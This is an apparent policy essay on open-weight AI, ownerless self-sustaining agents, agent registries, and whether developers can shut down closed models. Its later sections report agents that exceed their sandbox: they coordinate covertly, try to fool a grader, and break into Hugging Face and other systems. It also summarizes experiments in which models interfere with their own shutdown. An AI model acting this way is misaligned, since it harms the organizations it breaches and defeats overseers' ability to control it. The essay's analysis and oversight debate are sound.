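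Many of these defenses still work when the attacker is an agent. Patching a server, for example, closes the same hole to people and agents. Narayanan and Kapoor say the same downstream defenses are the main protection against misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against the intentions of its developer or user. Buterin similarly argues that an AI trying to take over the world would probably have to hack computers, create a plague or manipulate people, so people should build defenses against all three. The evidence on how well real defenders have done against agents is mixed.

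Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, their confidence that organizations will weed out badly behaved systems, depends on someone being able to shut those systems down. To explain why they doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe by following orders too literally, they imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as fast as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, they write, this "would lead to immediate shutdown and redesign." That is a sensible thing to expect of a company and its robot, but an open-weight agent whose owner has vanished has nobody to shut it down or redesign it.

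They acknowledge that some measures that would help if AI is a normal technology, including open model releases, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course. But if the warning comes late, changing course won't affect the models already published.

The oversight side's best answer is that there may not be enough time to build resilience. Thousands of hospitals, schools and power companies have to improve their security, mostly on tight budgets, and that is slow work. Buterin says the most compelling criticism of his 2023 writing on the subject was that superintelligence might be only about six years away, too soon to build all the defenses he wanted. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes this argument against Narayanan and Kapoor. It predicts a profound jump in capabilities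 and rejects their claim that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the transition could go badly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which they wrote shortly before the Fable order, they recall that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines in the internet's early days. Defenders eventually caught up. They also admit that the US government has done little to build resilience, because it is bad at the ordinary work of passing laws, funding programs and getting agencies to cooperate. The same weakness would presumably affect a licensing regime, but issuing an executive order that restricts a few companies is much easier than running a program to secure every hospital.

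Spreading AI widely also may not keep power evenly spread for long. Buterin learned this from Ethereum, where one program for running the network once had a share of over 70%. Its share fell below 45% only because people worked to reduce it. He worries that a balance among many superintelligent AIs would be even less stable, since the strongest could pull far ahead.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a post on LessWrong, also argues that slowing down defenders would be a mistake, but that the US and the West should keep control over where the technology goes. Strong defense and decentralization often appear together in this debate, and Buterin thinks they support each other, but a government could pursue strong defense without decentralization.

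### How much risk openness adds

People could make bombs, phishing emails and computer viruses long before open-weight models existed. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues therefore argued in a 2024 paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, that what matters is *marginal risk*:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose criminals would send a million phishing emails a day without a certain model and 1.1 million with it. The model is responsible for only the extra 100,000, and blaming it for all 1.1 million overstates the case for a ban by a factor of eleven. The paper asks researchers to name a specific threat, work out how serious it already is and what defenses exist, and then estimate what open models add. When it applied this standard to earlier studies, it found that the research was insufficient to say how much open models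 added.

The idea became popular with policymakers and also came up in the Fable dispute. Anthropic in effect defended its closed model by arguing that the marginal risk was close to zero, because other available models could find the same software flaws.

The 2024 paper was about human misuse, but its formula works just as well for loss of control. There it could show that openness adds a great deal of risk, although critics of regulation devised it to show the opposite. For bomb recipes, the comparison is with a search engine or a library, which may be nearly as useful to a terrorist. A lost agent can rent a server and keep working without a user, so the right comparison for an open-weight agent is a lost agent on a closed service, which the developer can cut off. In the earlier invented example, nearly all of the damage came after the point at which a developer would have stopped the agent.

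They have a good reply: similar open-weight models are already available. Anyone careless enough to lose control of an agent can already do so with one running on Kimi K3.1 Pro, so releasing another model of the same ability adds very little risk. This argument is correct but limited, and a regulator deciding on a single release should take it into account.

The comparison resets after every release, so small increases in harm can add up. If each of ten successive releases makes a lost agent 10% more harmful than the one before, every release could pass a test that allows increases of up to 10%, but a lost agent would end up doing about 2.6 times as much harm as at the start. Supporters of oversight would therefore do better to ask for a limit on the total increase, which regulators would have to set before the models come out. Opponents can answer that regulators will have to guess where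 to set it.

Narayanan and Kapoor are especially reluctant to restrict anyone based on such guesses. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and more measurements then resolved the question. They also argue that if a belief is open to reasonable dispute, a liberal government shouldn't use it to justify restricting what anyone may do.

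The asteroid comparison is helpful, but it doesn't fully fit open weights. Astronomers had years to keep measuring, and their measurements did not make an impact any more likely. A developer that publishes a model's weights while the research is still going on may create the danger that the research is meant to assess. This doesn't justify a permanent ban, but it is a decent argument for testing how well a model can survive by itself before releasing its weights. Narayanan and Kapoor could probably accept some version of this, since they already favor more research and more transparency from developers.

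The principle about freedom is harder to answer. Supporters of oversight can say that the state restricts many activities whose dangers people dispute, and that someone who publishes a dangerous model imposes the risk on everyone else. But they should give the public better evidence than one forecaster's probability estimate, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

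### Who obeys a ban

Howard's final, practical objection is that nobody can control a model's spread once it has been leaked or stolen. Limits on training hardware would not help much either, he argues, because people could join their gaming PCs together over the internet, as volunteers have done for scientific projects. To prevent this, governments would have to monitor every personal computer and be willing to bomb data centers in countries that refused to cooperate. Anything less would leave powerful AI with big companies, governments and criminals, and keep it from everyone else.

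Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI would be harder to contain than nuclear weapons. Even with enriched uranium to control, stopping the spread of the bomb has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. AI has no equivalent ingredient, they say, and rivals can match the leading models within months. Controls would therefore have to keep expanding, from open-weight models to online access, then perhaps to the movement of researchers between countries. Kapoor and Narayanan challenge supporters of restrictions to say at what point they would stop adding controls.

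They also point out that the US has a precedent for this. The government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals could use it to hide their messages, and it opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Protesters wore T-shirts with encryption code printed on them. The government eventually lifted the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

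Howard was right that models would spread. In July 2023 he judged the best open models to be below GPT-4, and today's best open models trail the leading closed ones by only months. His view of who would build them has held up less well, since the strongest open models still come from companies with offices and data centers, such as Moonshot and Z.ai, which a government can find and regulate. He also advised regulators to wait, citing an estimate that now looks far too low, which put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%.

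Supporters of this reply tend to underestimate how much weaker it is when the concern is loss of control rather than misuse. A ban meant to stop crime may fail almost completely, because the criminals it targets would ignore it. But most of the people who might lose control of an agent through carelessness are law-abiding hobbyists and companies, and they would mostly comply.

In the earlier example, a thousand operators together had about a 63% chance of losing an agent in a given year. If a ban persuades 990 of them to stop, the chance that any of the remaining ten loses one is about 1%. People who defy bans are probably less careful than average, but even if each of these ten were ten times as likely to lose an agent, the combined chance would be only about 10%. A ban that some operators defy can therefore still prevent most accidents. But it would have to be in place before the weights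 are released and cover the countries where most of the operators live. Howard's objection still applies to models that people have already downloaded.

His alternative is to regulate how people use AI and leave development alone. A model only calculates numbers, he says, so it can't cause harm until someone connects it to something. He wants the law to hold that person responsible, and to require disclosure and safety checks when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. This is reasonable for a hospital or a bank, but it works badly for an agent that has outlasted its user, since there may be nobody left to hold responsible or to make the disclosures.

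Buterin would put liability mainly on users, because that would push them toward AI that acts as an extension of a person and away from AI that sustains itself. Some users are anonymous or have no money, so he would also put liability on companies that offer AI as a service, and perhaps on developers. As a general principle, he suggests a kind of tax on control, under which people may build things they don't control but must use some of any control they keep for public purposes.

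For runaway agents, that principle seems backward. It puts the heaviest burden on a developer that can still switch its model off and the lightest on one that has given up that ability, so a company could avoid the burden by publishing its weights. Buterin thought this was manageable because the most powerful models would probably be closed. Kimi K3.1 Pro nearly matched the best closed models when it came out, which makes that less certain.

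Another of his proposals is better suited to an agent without an owner. He would hold the owners or operators of equipment liable if an AI takes it over, for instance by hacking it, and uses it to do catastrophic harm. Nearly every hijacked server has an owner, and the threat of a lawsuit would give that owner a strong reason to secure it. The rule would be hard on a small clinic with old computers. It would also miss an agent that rents its servers instead of hacking them.

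## The case for living with agents nobody controls

Central oversight is meant to keep sovereign agents from escaping control, and Buterin's program is meant to have defenses ready if they do. People who hold a third position assume that such agents will escape control despite any bans. They expect some of the agents to do honest work, and want governments to make that work more rewarding for them than crime.

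Dean Ball makes the fullest case for living with agents nobody controls in *On the Loose*, an essay of September 1, 2026, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He was already working for OpenAI when he wrote it. *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company hired him in June, ahead of its planned stock market listing. In *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), a later lecture, OpenAI lists him as its head of strategic futures and says the views are his own. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (Revolving Door Project, 2026), a critical profile, notes that he is also a non-resident senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

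### Agents that pay their own way

Ball takes the idea of a "self-sovereign" agent from the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song and three co-authors. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give such an agent four properties:

- Operational independence: it can do its work without a person watching in real time.
- Resource autonomy: it can earn, manage and spend enough money to keep running without a sponsor.
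- Distributed presence, which the paper calls persistence: it can move or copy itself between hosts, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it can change its methods and tools when conditions change.

Ball describes the first property as an agent's ability to decide what it wants to do, but the agents in the paper pursue a goal that a developer chose, such as steady revenue, and can't change it. A self-sovereign agent could therefore be as mundane as a money-earning program that keeps running after its owner has lost interest.

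Qu and colleagues describe four levels on the way there. At the first, a human pays the bills and can end the agent by stopping. An agent reaches the second when it breaks even:

expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

At the second level, an agent still depends on one host, which can cut it off however much money it has. At the third level it starts new copies faster than anyone takes them down, and at the fourth it also rewrites its own methods to get around new defenses. The paper mentions an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week, and a model that costs roughly $1 an hour to run. Running that model nonstop on that income would cost about $168 a week, leaving about $32 for everything else. According to the paper, no agent was known to have reached the fourth level as of April 2026.

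### Why Ball thinks nobody can prevent them

Ball's first reason is that businesses want most of these traits. A company will pay for an agent that works unattended for weeks, handles money and repairs its own tools. Any capable agent with a long task, conscious or not, also has a reason to protect its funds, passwords and copies, because losing them would keep it from finishing. A careful developer can train its models not to behave this way, but nobody can make every developer do the same.

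He also expects some people to release sovereign agents on purpose. He writes in Hyperdimensional that he has met people, some of them well funded, who intend to do so, either as performance art or because they believe mere computation can't be unsafe. Milder versions already exist. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 whose agents hold their own cryptocurrency wallets, issue tokens to pay their running costs and create successors. Their technology can seal an agent's keys so that even the person who deployed it can't take them back. But most agents of this kind have only one source of income, usually meme coins, so Qu and colleagues consider them fragile.

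Once loose, the agents could work in swarms that mix several companies' models and rent servers from dozens of cloud providers. Ball thinks such swarms would be extremely hard to dismantle.

Ball thinks the number of sovereign agents will be limited by what they can earn. Most software costs almost nothing to run once it exists, but every copy of a leading AI model needs a lot of computing power that somebody has to pay for. He expects the agents to take freelance work online and compete with each other until it pays only enough to keep them running. Crime often pays better, so he guesses that many will turn to theft or search public data for secrets, such as affairs, that they can use against people. He is very unsure how many agents such an economy would support, and allows that there may be few.

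The limit is real but somewhat weaker than he suggests. Agents that hijack other people's servers don't pay for computing, and the price is falling for those that do.

### Would a ban breed crime?

Ball argues against a total ban by analogy with the War on Drugs, which he thinks made the drug trade more harmful. He reasons that if the law treats every sovereign agent as an outlaw, even a well-behaved one can't earn money legally and is left with crime. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make a starker argument. If an agent has its own goals, no lawful way to pursue them, and good reason to expect humans to shut it down, its best strategy is to disempower humans first.

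The drug analogy leaves out the agents that would run out of money. Suppose, with invented numbers, a thousand sovereign agents can support themselves when lawful work is open to them, and a hundred are criminals. A ban removes the lawful income of the other 900. If half of them turn to crime and the rest run out of money, there are now 550 criminals, and Ball is right. But perhaps only 45 have the skill or inclination for crime, which would bring the total to 145. A ban also makes enforcement simpler, since a cloud company can cut off any ownerless agent without proving that it did something wrong. If that halves the number of criminals, about 73 remain, fewer than the 100 before the ban.

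Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. The drug trade survived prohibition because millions of customers kept paying, but few people would miss an ownerless agent if an agent with an owner did the same work for the same price.

Ball cautiously applies the same reasoning to open-weight models, writing in a parenthesis that it is "plausible to argue" that people should want more of them for self-defense. If sovereign agents will exist regardless, a ban on open weights takes good models away from a hospital trying to protect its network, while the agents keep the copies they have. But the agents would run on the same models. If a new release halves the cost of running a useful agent, the same criminal income supports twice as many of them. More open-weight models therefore help both sides, and Ball doesn't explain why defenders would gain more.

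### An identity for every agent

Ball proposes an identification system instead of a ban. Every agent would carry a persistent identifier, much as an American keeps one Social Security number for life, and human users would need identifiers too. When someone sends an agent to order a product or contact a business, the other party could see that the agent belongs to a particular person, who would be held responsible for negligent or malicious use. Linking an agent to a person would be mandatory in many cases.

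Ownerless agents would get their own identifiers, and the law-abiding ones could trade. If one committed crimes, the system would blacklist it from the legitimate economy and freeze any assets it held. Ball would also make it hard for ownerless agents to affect the physical world. They might not be able to buy real estate, for example, and only an agent with a responsible human behind it could operate a bulldozer.

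He wants to keep anonymous human speech. People could still have anonymous social media accounts, and the system could confirm that a human runs an account without revealing which human. But nobody could anonymously rent large amounts of computing power or order synthetic DNA.

Other proposals have no place for ownerless agents. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design from a workshop that August, in which an agent must register with a third party and name a responsible legal person. The agent then shows a pseudonym that, like a license plate, means little to a stranger but lets the registry trace the person if the agent does harm. The economist Shruti Rajagopalan also wants a human to be responsible for an agent. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), she tested five liability doctrines on agents with no identifiable developer or deployer,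 and each failed because there was nobody to hold responsible.

Requiring every agent to have a human owner would in effect ban ownerless agents, so Ball's objection to bans applies. But his own plan would let ownerless agents trade legally, which gives anyone who wants profit without liability a reason to release one and secretly collect the money. Qu and colleagues warn that legal personhood for agents could shield people in this way, and they would keep anyone who enables or benefits from an agent liable for it. Ball could adopt that rule easily enough, since he thinks people may one day regard deliberate releases as crimes.

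### Inevitable, but how many and how soon?

Ball's evidence supports the claim that at least one sovereign agent will eventually exist somewhere, because a few people want to release one and no government can watch everyone. But his case against regulation depends on a much stronger claim, that restrictions would barely change how many such agents there are or when they arrive. That doesn't follow from inevitability, since laws against murder save lives even though some murders will always happen.

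The paper he draws on, by Qu and colleagues, supports only the modest claim. They write that "centralized control affects prevalence, not existence", and that regulation would reduce releases by people who obey the law. They add that even rare agents could matter a lot, as early computer viruses did. This is a fair point, especially if one agent can copy itself many times, but such copying would make the date of the first escape matter even more.

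Restrictions can be worth having even if someone will inevitably release a successful sovereign agent, because they can delay the first release. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of that release in any given year is 50% without restrictions and 10% with them. It is practically certain to happen eventually either way, but restrictions raise the average wait from two years to ten, and the chance of getting through five years without a release from about 3% to 59%.

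Ball's own proposal needs the extra time. He says the world is nowhere near having the identity system he describes, and that a genuine loss of control is entirely possible without it. Engineers are still at an early stage. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that identifying agents was a recurring theme at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, but that much of the discussion went over problems the field has had for decades. Restrictions also slow down defenders, and delay only helps if people use the time. Even so, someone who accepts everything Ball says about identity has a good reason to support slowing the spread of the most capable weights until the system exists.

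Some critics think the talk of inevitability is self-serving. A reader of *On the Loose* called it outrageous that people at "uncontrollable super-weapons corporations" keep describing the danger as inevitable and say they will stop only if someone makes them. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) similarly criticizes technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. *There are no “rogue” AI agents* (Higgins, 2026) argues that even the word "rogue" excuses companies like OpenAI by treating software they failed to restrict as if it had a will of its own.

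Ball expected readers to dismiss his essay as hype meant to shut down open-weight competitors before OpenAI's stock market listing, and replied that he was telling them a ban would not work. That is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI wants its competitors banned, but it doesn't address the reader's complaint that calling the outcome inevitable gives OpenAI an excuse not to slow down. Ball writes that there is "probably nothing we could have ever done" to avoid the outcome, which is a convenient belief for anyone who works at a leading AI company but could still be true. Two months before OpenAI hired Ball, Song and her co-authors, who work at two universities, argued that these agents were a near-term possibility.

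Ball's main metaphor, of agents as a new species, is also open to doubt. In a post quoted by New Savanna (2025), the AI policy researcher Séb Krier says future AIs could be separate beings with their own goals, but that this is "certainly not self-evident", since agents can still be tools.

At Harvard that October, Ball attacked the industry's "silent consensus" that AI will replace humans as the driving force in society, and said he detested the sense of inevitability, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). This is compatible with his prediction that sovereign agents will probably arrive soon, because such agents could exist without running the world. But he also argued there that people who predicted mass joblessness had overestimated how fast AI would displace humans, and the same caution about speed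 should apply to his own prediction.

### Would an outlaw agent care?

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed letting AI agents run their own corporations. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that nobody can punish something with no money to lose and no body to imprison. Milei replied that an agent that values its survival would fear bankruptcy.

*Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, an essay by Pearson and the economist Tyler Cowen, examines whether that threat could work. The threat requires an agent that keeps the same identity over time, wants money and holds assets that a court can reach. Wanting money is the easiest condition to meet, because every agent needs computing power. In the essay's example, even an agent that wants only to read Proust all day would mind a fine, because it would have less money to spend on computing and could read less.

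Identifying agents is harder, because an agent can copy itself, split or switch to another model. Yonathan Arbel, Goldstein and Salib suggest in *How to Count AIs* that the law should create a kind of corporation for agents and attach the duties to that instead. Whoever holds the corporation's cryptographic key would be able to act in its name. But an agent could use its registered identity for honest business and commit crimes without it, or keep dozens of identities and abandon any that got into trouble.

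Ball's answer might be to blacklist a whole model family when its agents misbehave, one of two options he considers. An agent couldn't escape the ban by taking a new name, because the system would bar every ownerless agent running the same model. He hopes this would give the AI systems that increasingly do AI research a reason to align their successors well. The idea suits closed models much better than open-weight ones. Moonshot can't control what strangers do with Kimi, and they can fine-tune it or merge it with another model until nobody can tell which family the result belongs to. Blacklisting would also weaken each agent's incentive to obey the law, because it could be barred for other agents' crimes.

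A blacklist also deters an agent only as much as the agent values what it would lose. If lawful work pays barely enough to survive on, as Ball expects, and crime pays well, losing lawful customers is a small penalty. Losing access to computing power is a much bigger one, so Pearson and Cowen would start by requiring credentials from anyone who rents it. They acknowledge that this would miss agents running open-source models on their own hardware. An agent could also steal credentials or pay a person to open an account.

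Pearson and Cowen conclude that financial penalties could make a mostly law-abiding agent more careful, much as speeding tickets do for drivers, but would probably not deter a malicious one. Ball and Howard make a similar complaint about bans, which the worst offenders ignore. A registry at least offers the others something in return for obeying. Some of the protection may not require a registry. Desai (2026), a legal scholar, argues that ordinary software design already constrains agents in several ways, because companies control what visiting programs may do on their servers. An agent that breaks into a server can escape those limits.

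### Who would keep the register

Ball doubts that the US government could lead the effort, because he considers it generally incompetent and Americans distrust federal identification schemes. He thinks a new startup or nonprofit might build the system, with government as a partner. Hadfield and colleagues propose that industry begin with existing standards and third-party registries, without a new law or agency. A neutral party could hold the sensitive data and release it only through due process after an agent caused harm.

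A registry wouldn't decide who may train a model or publish its weights, so neither plan is central oversight in the usual sense. But if cloud companies rent only to registered agents, whoever can cancel a registration can shut down any agent running on rented computers. The US government got Anthropic to switch off Fable within hours, and it could send a similar order to a registry. Honest agents would be the easiest to stop this way. Ball's version would also affect ordinary life more than licensing a few AI companies would, because it gives every human user an identifier.

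Supporters of decentralization are likely to object to this. Blockchain Commons argues that a capability that depends on someone's approval is a permission rather than a right, and advises people to own their models, hardware and keys. *NostrAgent* (2026) offers a partial compromise, in which agents prove their identity and vouch for one another without a registration authority. But a human operator controls each identity, so the design doesn't cover agents without owners. It also has no central body that could blacklist an agent.

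Dividing the power would make abuse harder. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly while nobody can settle disputes between them. He would prefer different institutions to hold different powers. For instance, one body could issue identifiers while a court decided on blacklisting and heard appeals. Competing registries would also keep any one registry from becoming too powerful, but agents could then choose the most lenient. Shipping, whose rules Rajagopalan partly draws on, has had this problem for decades because owners can register their vessels in countries that apply little scrutiny.

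## Can closed AI models really be shut down?

All three positions assume that the developer of a closed model can switch it off. In the worked example from the case for central oversight, a developer stops a lost agent after two days. In practice, someone at the company has to notice the agent, be able and willing to stop it, and reach every copy of the model. If any of these conditions isn't met, the agent keeps running, as it would if the weights were public.

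### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did. Two investigators from METR, which tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and analyzed the records of about 1,300 agent runs. A technical report from OpenAI covers the company's response in more detail.

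The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw. Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them with the usual safeguards off to measure their full ability. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

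Some of the tasks seem to have been unintentionally impossible. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's own runs. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other.

They held those discussions through a shared service for downloading software packages. On July 8 one stuck agent found that it could leave a note there asking for help, and others soon replied. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and a few had become coordinators that assigned work to many of the others.

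Much of that work was pointless, because within hours the agents had found a way to generate the answers to their tasks, and METR believes they could have submitted those answers for full marks. But they had read the paper behind the test and wrongly concluded that an automated grader would check how they got each answer, so they looked for ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked.

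On July 10 an agent found publicly visible Hugging Face login credentials online. The next day the agents ran their first commands on the company's production servers, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several clusters of machines. About 700 agents took part, and many acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. METR's search found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

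Early on July 12, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them but doesn't know which. OpenAI says it did not yet know about the attack, so it would not have shut them down in response. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. It found evidence that the attackers were its own agents only on July 20. By then Hugging Face had already contained the threat and the FBI knew about it, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

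OpenAI still held the weights, so it could have ended the attack at any point. It just didn't know that it needed to.

### How long it takes to notice

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led staff to agents doing much the same during an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' heavy traffic crashed the package service, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on July 7. A faster alarm alone would not have fixed this, because people had seen the agents misbehave and underestimated how serious it was.

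Hugging Face was much quicker, but it also found room to improve. The agents had done most of their damage on a Saturday and Sunday, and the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says a serious alert will now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Another OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on June 18. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August, when the Hugging Face attack led it to review old runs, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian and other outlets. The company did not email the government, through a public inbox, until September 10, 84 days after the intrusion. Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that officials were furious.

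The government did not act especially quickly either. Staff read the email on September 11, told the country's cyber-defense agency on September 15, and first contacted OpenAI for details on September 22.

Anthropic began searching its own tests two days after OpenAI's public disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude had broken into real organizations' systems. Claude had been told in its prompts that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither of the two organizations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

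The first search also missed a case from January, which staff found in August. In a longer assessment that September, Anthropic described a wider search of about 481 million records, which found no further cases as serious as these four.

| Intrusion | When it happened | When the developer noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 11 | July 20 | 9 days |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 18 | mid-August | about 8 weeks |
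| Earliest case from the first search (Anthropic) | April | July | about 3 months |
| Case the first search missed (Anthropic) | January | August | about 7 months |

Anthropic's runs had already ended by the time it looked, so there was nothing left to shut down. Each had lasted between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and even the shortest delay in the table is several times longer than that.

These figures probably overstate the delay for agents that customers run. The intrusions came from the companies' own training and testing, and in the best-documented cases the usual safeguards were off. OpenAI says the reviewing system it offers customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. It also says the monitoring it has since added to its research would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Improving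 our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system that blocks an apparent escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person.

However, the table includes only intrusions that someone found, and Anthropic looked for its own only after OpenAI's made the news. Developers and outside testers have also found weaknesses in companies' internal monitoring, so some agents will probably get past the new alarms.

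### Whether the switch works

OpenAI's first effective alarm came on July 19, when agents broke into the company's own research systems. The alert arrived at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including keys to other systems, and gained control of one of the underlying machines.

Completing the shutdown took much longer. By July 23 staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the research model's family, but on July 29 OpenAI found and stopped one more version. When it published its report, it was still building a tool to halt a whole category of tests at once. Shutting down a closed model can therefore require many people to search for what is still running.

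Stopping the agents also doesn't remove what they leave behind. OpenAI's rebuild of the package service on July 6 erased the agents' old message board, but agents set up a new one within two days. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents were using the old board, so by then the model may well have learned to use one. On July 19, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access.

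An agent might also try to prevent its own shutdown. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, tested this in 2025 by giving models easy math problems. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down if the model asked for the next problem. In an early round, OpenAI's o3 model interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish later tested more models in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) and found interference rates as high as 97% for some combinations of model and prompt wording.

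Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, offered a more mundane explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown conflicted, and the prompt did not make clear which mattered more. When the prompt said that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested, including o3, stopped interfering. Palisade then tried clearer wording too and found much less interference overall, but Grok 4 and o3 still interfered in some runs.

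Newer experiments go beyond math problems. In 2026 Palisade put Grok 4 in control of a robot dog with a shutdown button. After seeing a person press the button, the model interfered with the shutdown in 3 of 10 runs with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. The same year, Potter and colleagues at Berkeley reported that models sometimes interfered with the shutdown of other models without being asked to protect them.

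Nobody had set up the agents in the Hugging Face records to test for self-preservation, and the records are mostly evidence against it. Agents repeatedly volunteered for experiments that could end their runs, because the results might help the others. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". When Hugging Face cut off access, at least one agent decided to wait. This behavior fits a drive to finish the task, and perhaps to help other agents, much better than a drive to survive.

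That is only partly reassuring, since an agent that prevents its shutdown to finish its math problems is still running. Clear instructions helped in the laboratory, but agents in ExploitGym were also clearly instructed to use only one flaw, and hundreds of them looked for other routes.

A shutdown switch is safer where the agent can't reach it. In Palisade's math experiment, the model could control the computer that held the shutdown mechanism, whereas a developer can stop the separate machines that run the model. This protection gets weaker if agents break into the developer's own systems. OpenAI's agents did so and OpenAI still regained control, but the agents were trying to pass a test, not to keep OpenAI out.

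In Anthropic's January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. Giving every agent an easy way to quit would take little effort and might have prevented that intrusion, though it would not stop an agent that persisted anyway.

### Whether anyone would use it

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day its review turned up the first suspicious records. But a company loses much less by pausing some tests than by withdrawing a model that customers depend on.

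OpenAI shut down one of the two models behind the Hugging Face attack, a research model that only a small number of employees used, along with the models derived from it. It kept the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, on sale. OpenAI had decent reasons for this. Sol had played a much smaller part in the attack, and OpenAI found that the instructions and software in its products could cut a model's tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. But Sol was also the only one of the two with paying customers, so the episode is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if a popular model were mainly responsible for an attack.

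The decision to shut down a model depends partly on how narrowly the developer can target the shutdown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a suspected rogue agent will do $200 million of damage today if it really is rogue, and that withdrawing the model for the day would cost its developer $50 million. A developer that had to pay for all the damage would withdraw the model once it was more than 25% sure the agent was rogue. If it could instead close one customer's account at a cost of $10,000, it would do so once the chance exceeded one in 20,000.

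Developers usually don't pay for all the damage, though. If this one expected to pay only a tenth, or $20 million, withdrawing the model would lose money even if the developer were certain about the agent. It might still withdraw the model out of conscience, to protect its reputation, or because of government pressure, as when an official order got Fable switched off within hours. The cost of withdrawal also grows as more hospitals, banks and software companies build a model into their work. A developer can reduce that cost by keeping an older model ready as a substitute.

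Some of the pressure to shut down a dangerous closed model might come from the developer's own employees. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be safely released. The article draws on more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news story but does not show how common the view is. These employees would presumably support switching off a dangerous model, but they may not get to decide.

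Holding back a model's release doesn't switch it off, because the model can still run inside the company. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for release. Shutting down an internal model avoids upsetting customers, but the company still needs a way to shut it down, and its own researchers may come to depend on it too.

### Whether it would reach every copy

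The weights of a closed model can be stored in many places. A developer saves many versions during training, and OpenAI overlooked one of them in its July shutdown. Anthropic also sells Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so stopping every copy may require several companies to act. That could slow a shutdown, particularly at night or across borders, but the cloud companies would also have a chance to stop a model if its developer won't.

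Theft is a much bigger problem, because the developer cannot switch off a stolen copy. A stolen closed model is in effect an open-weight model with far fewer users.

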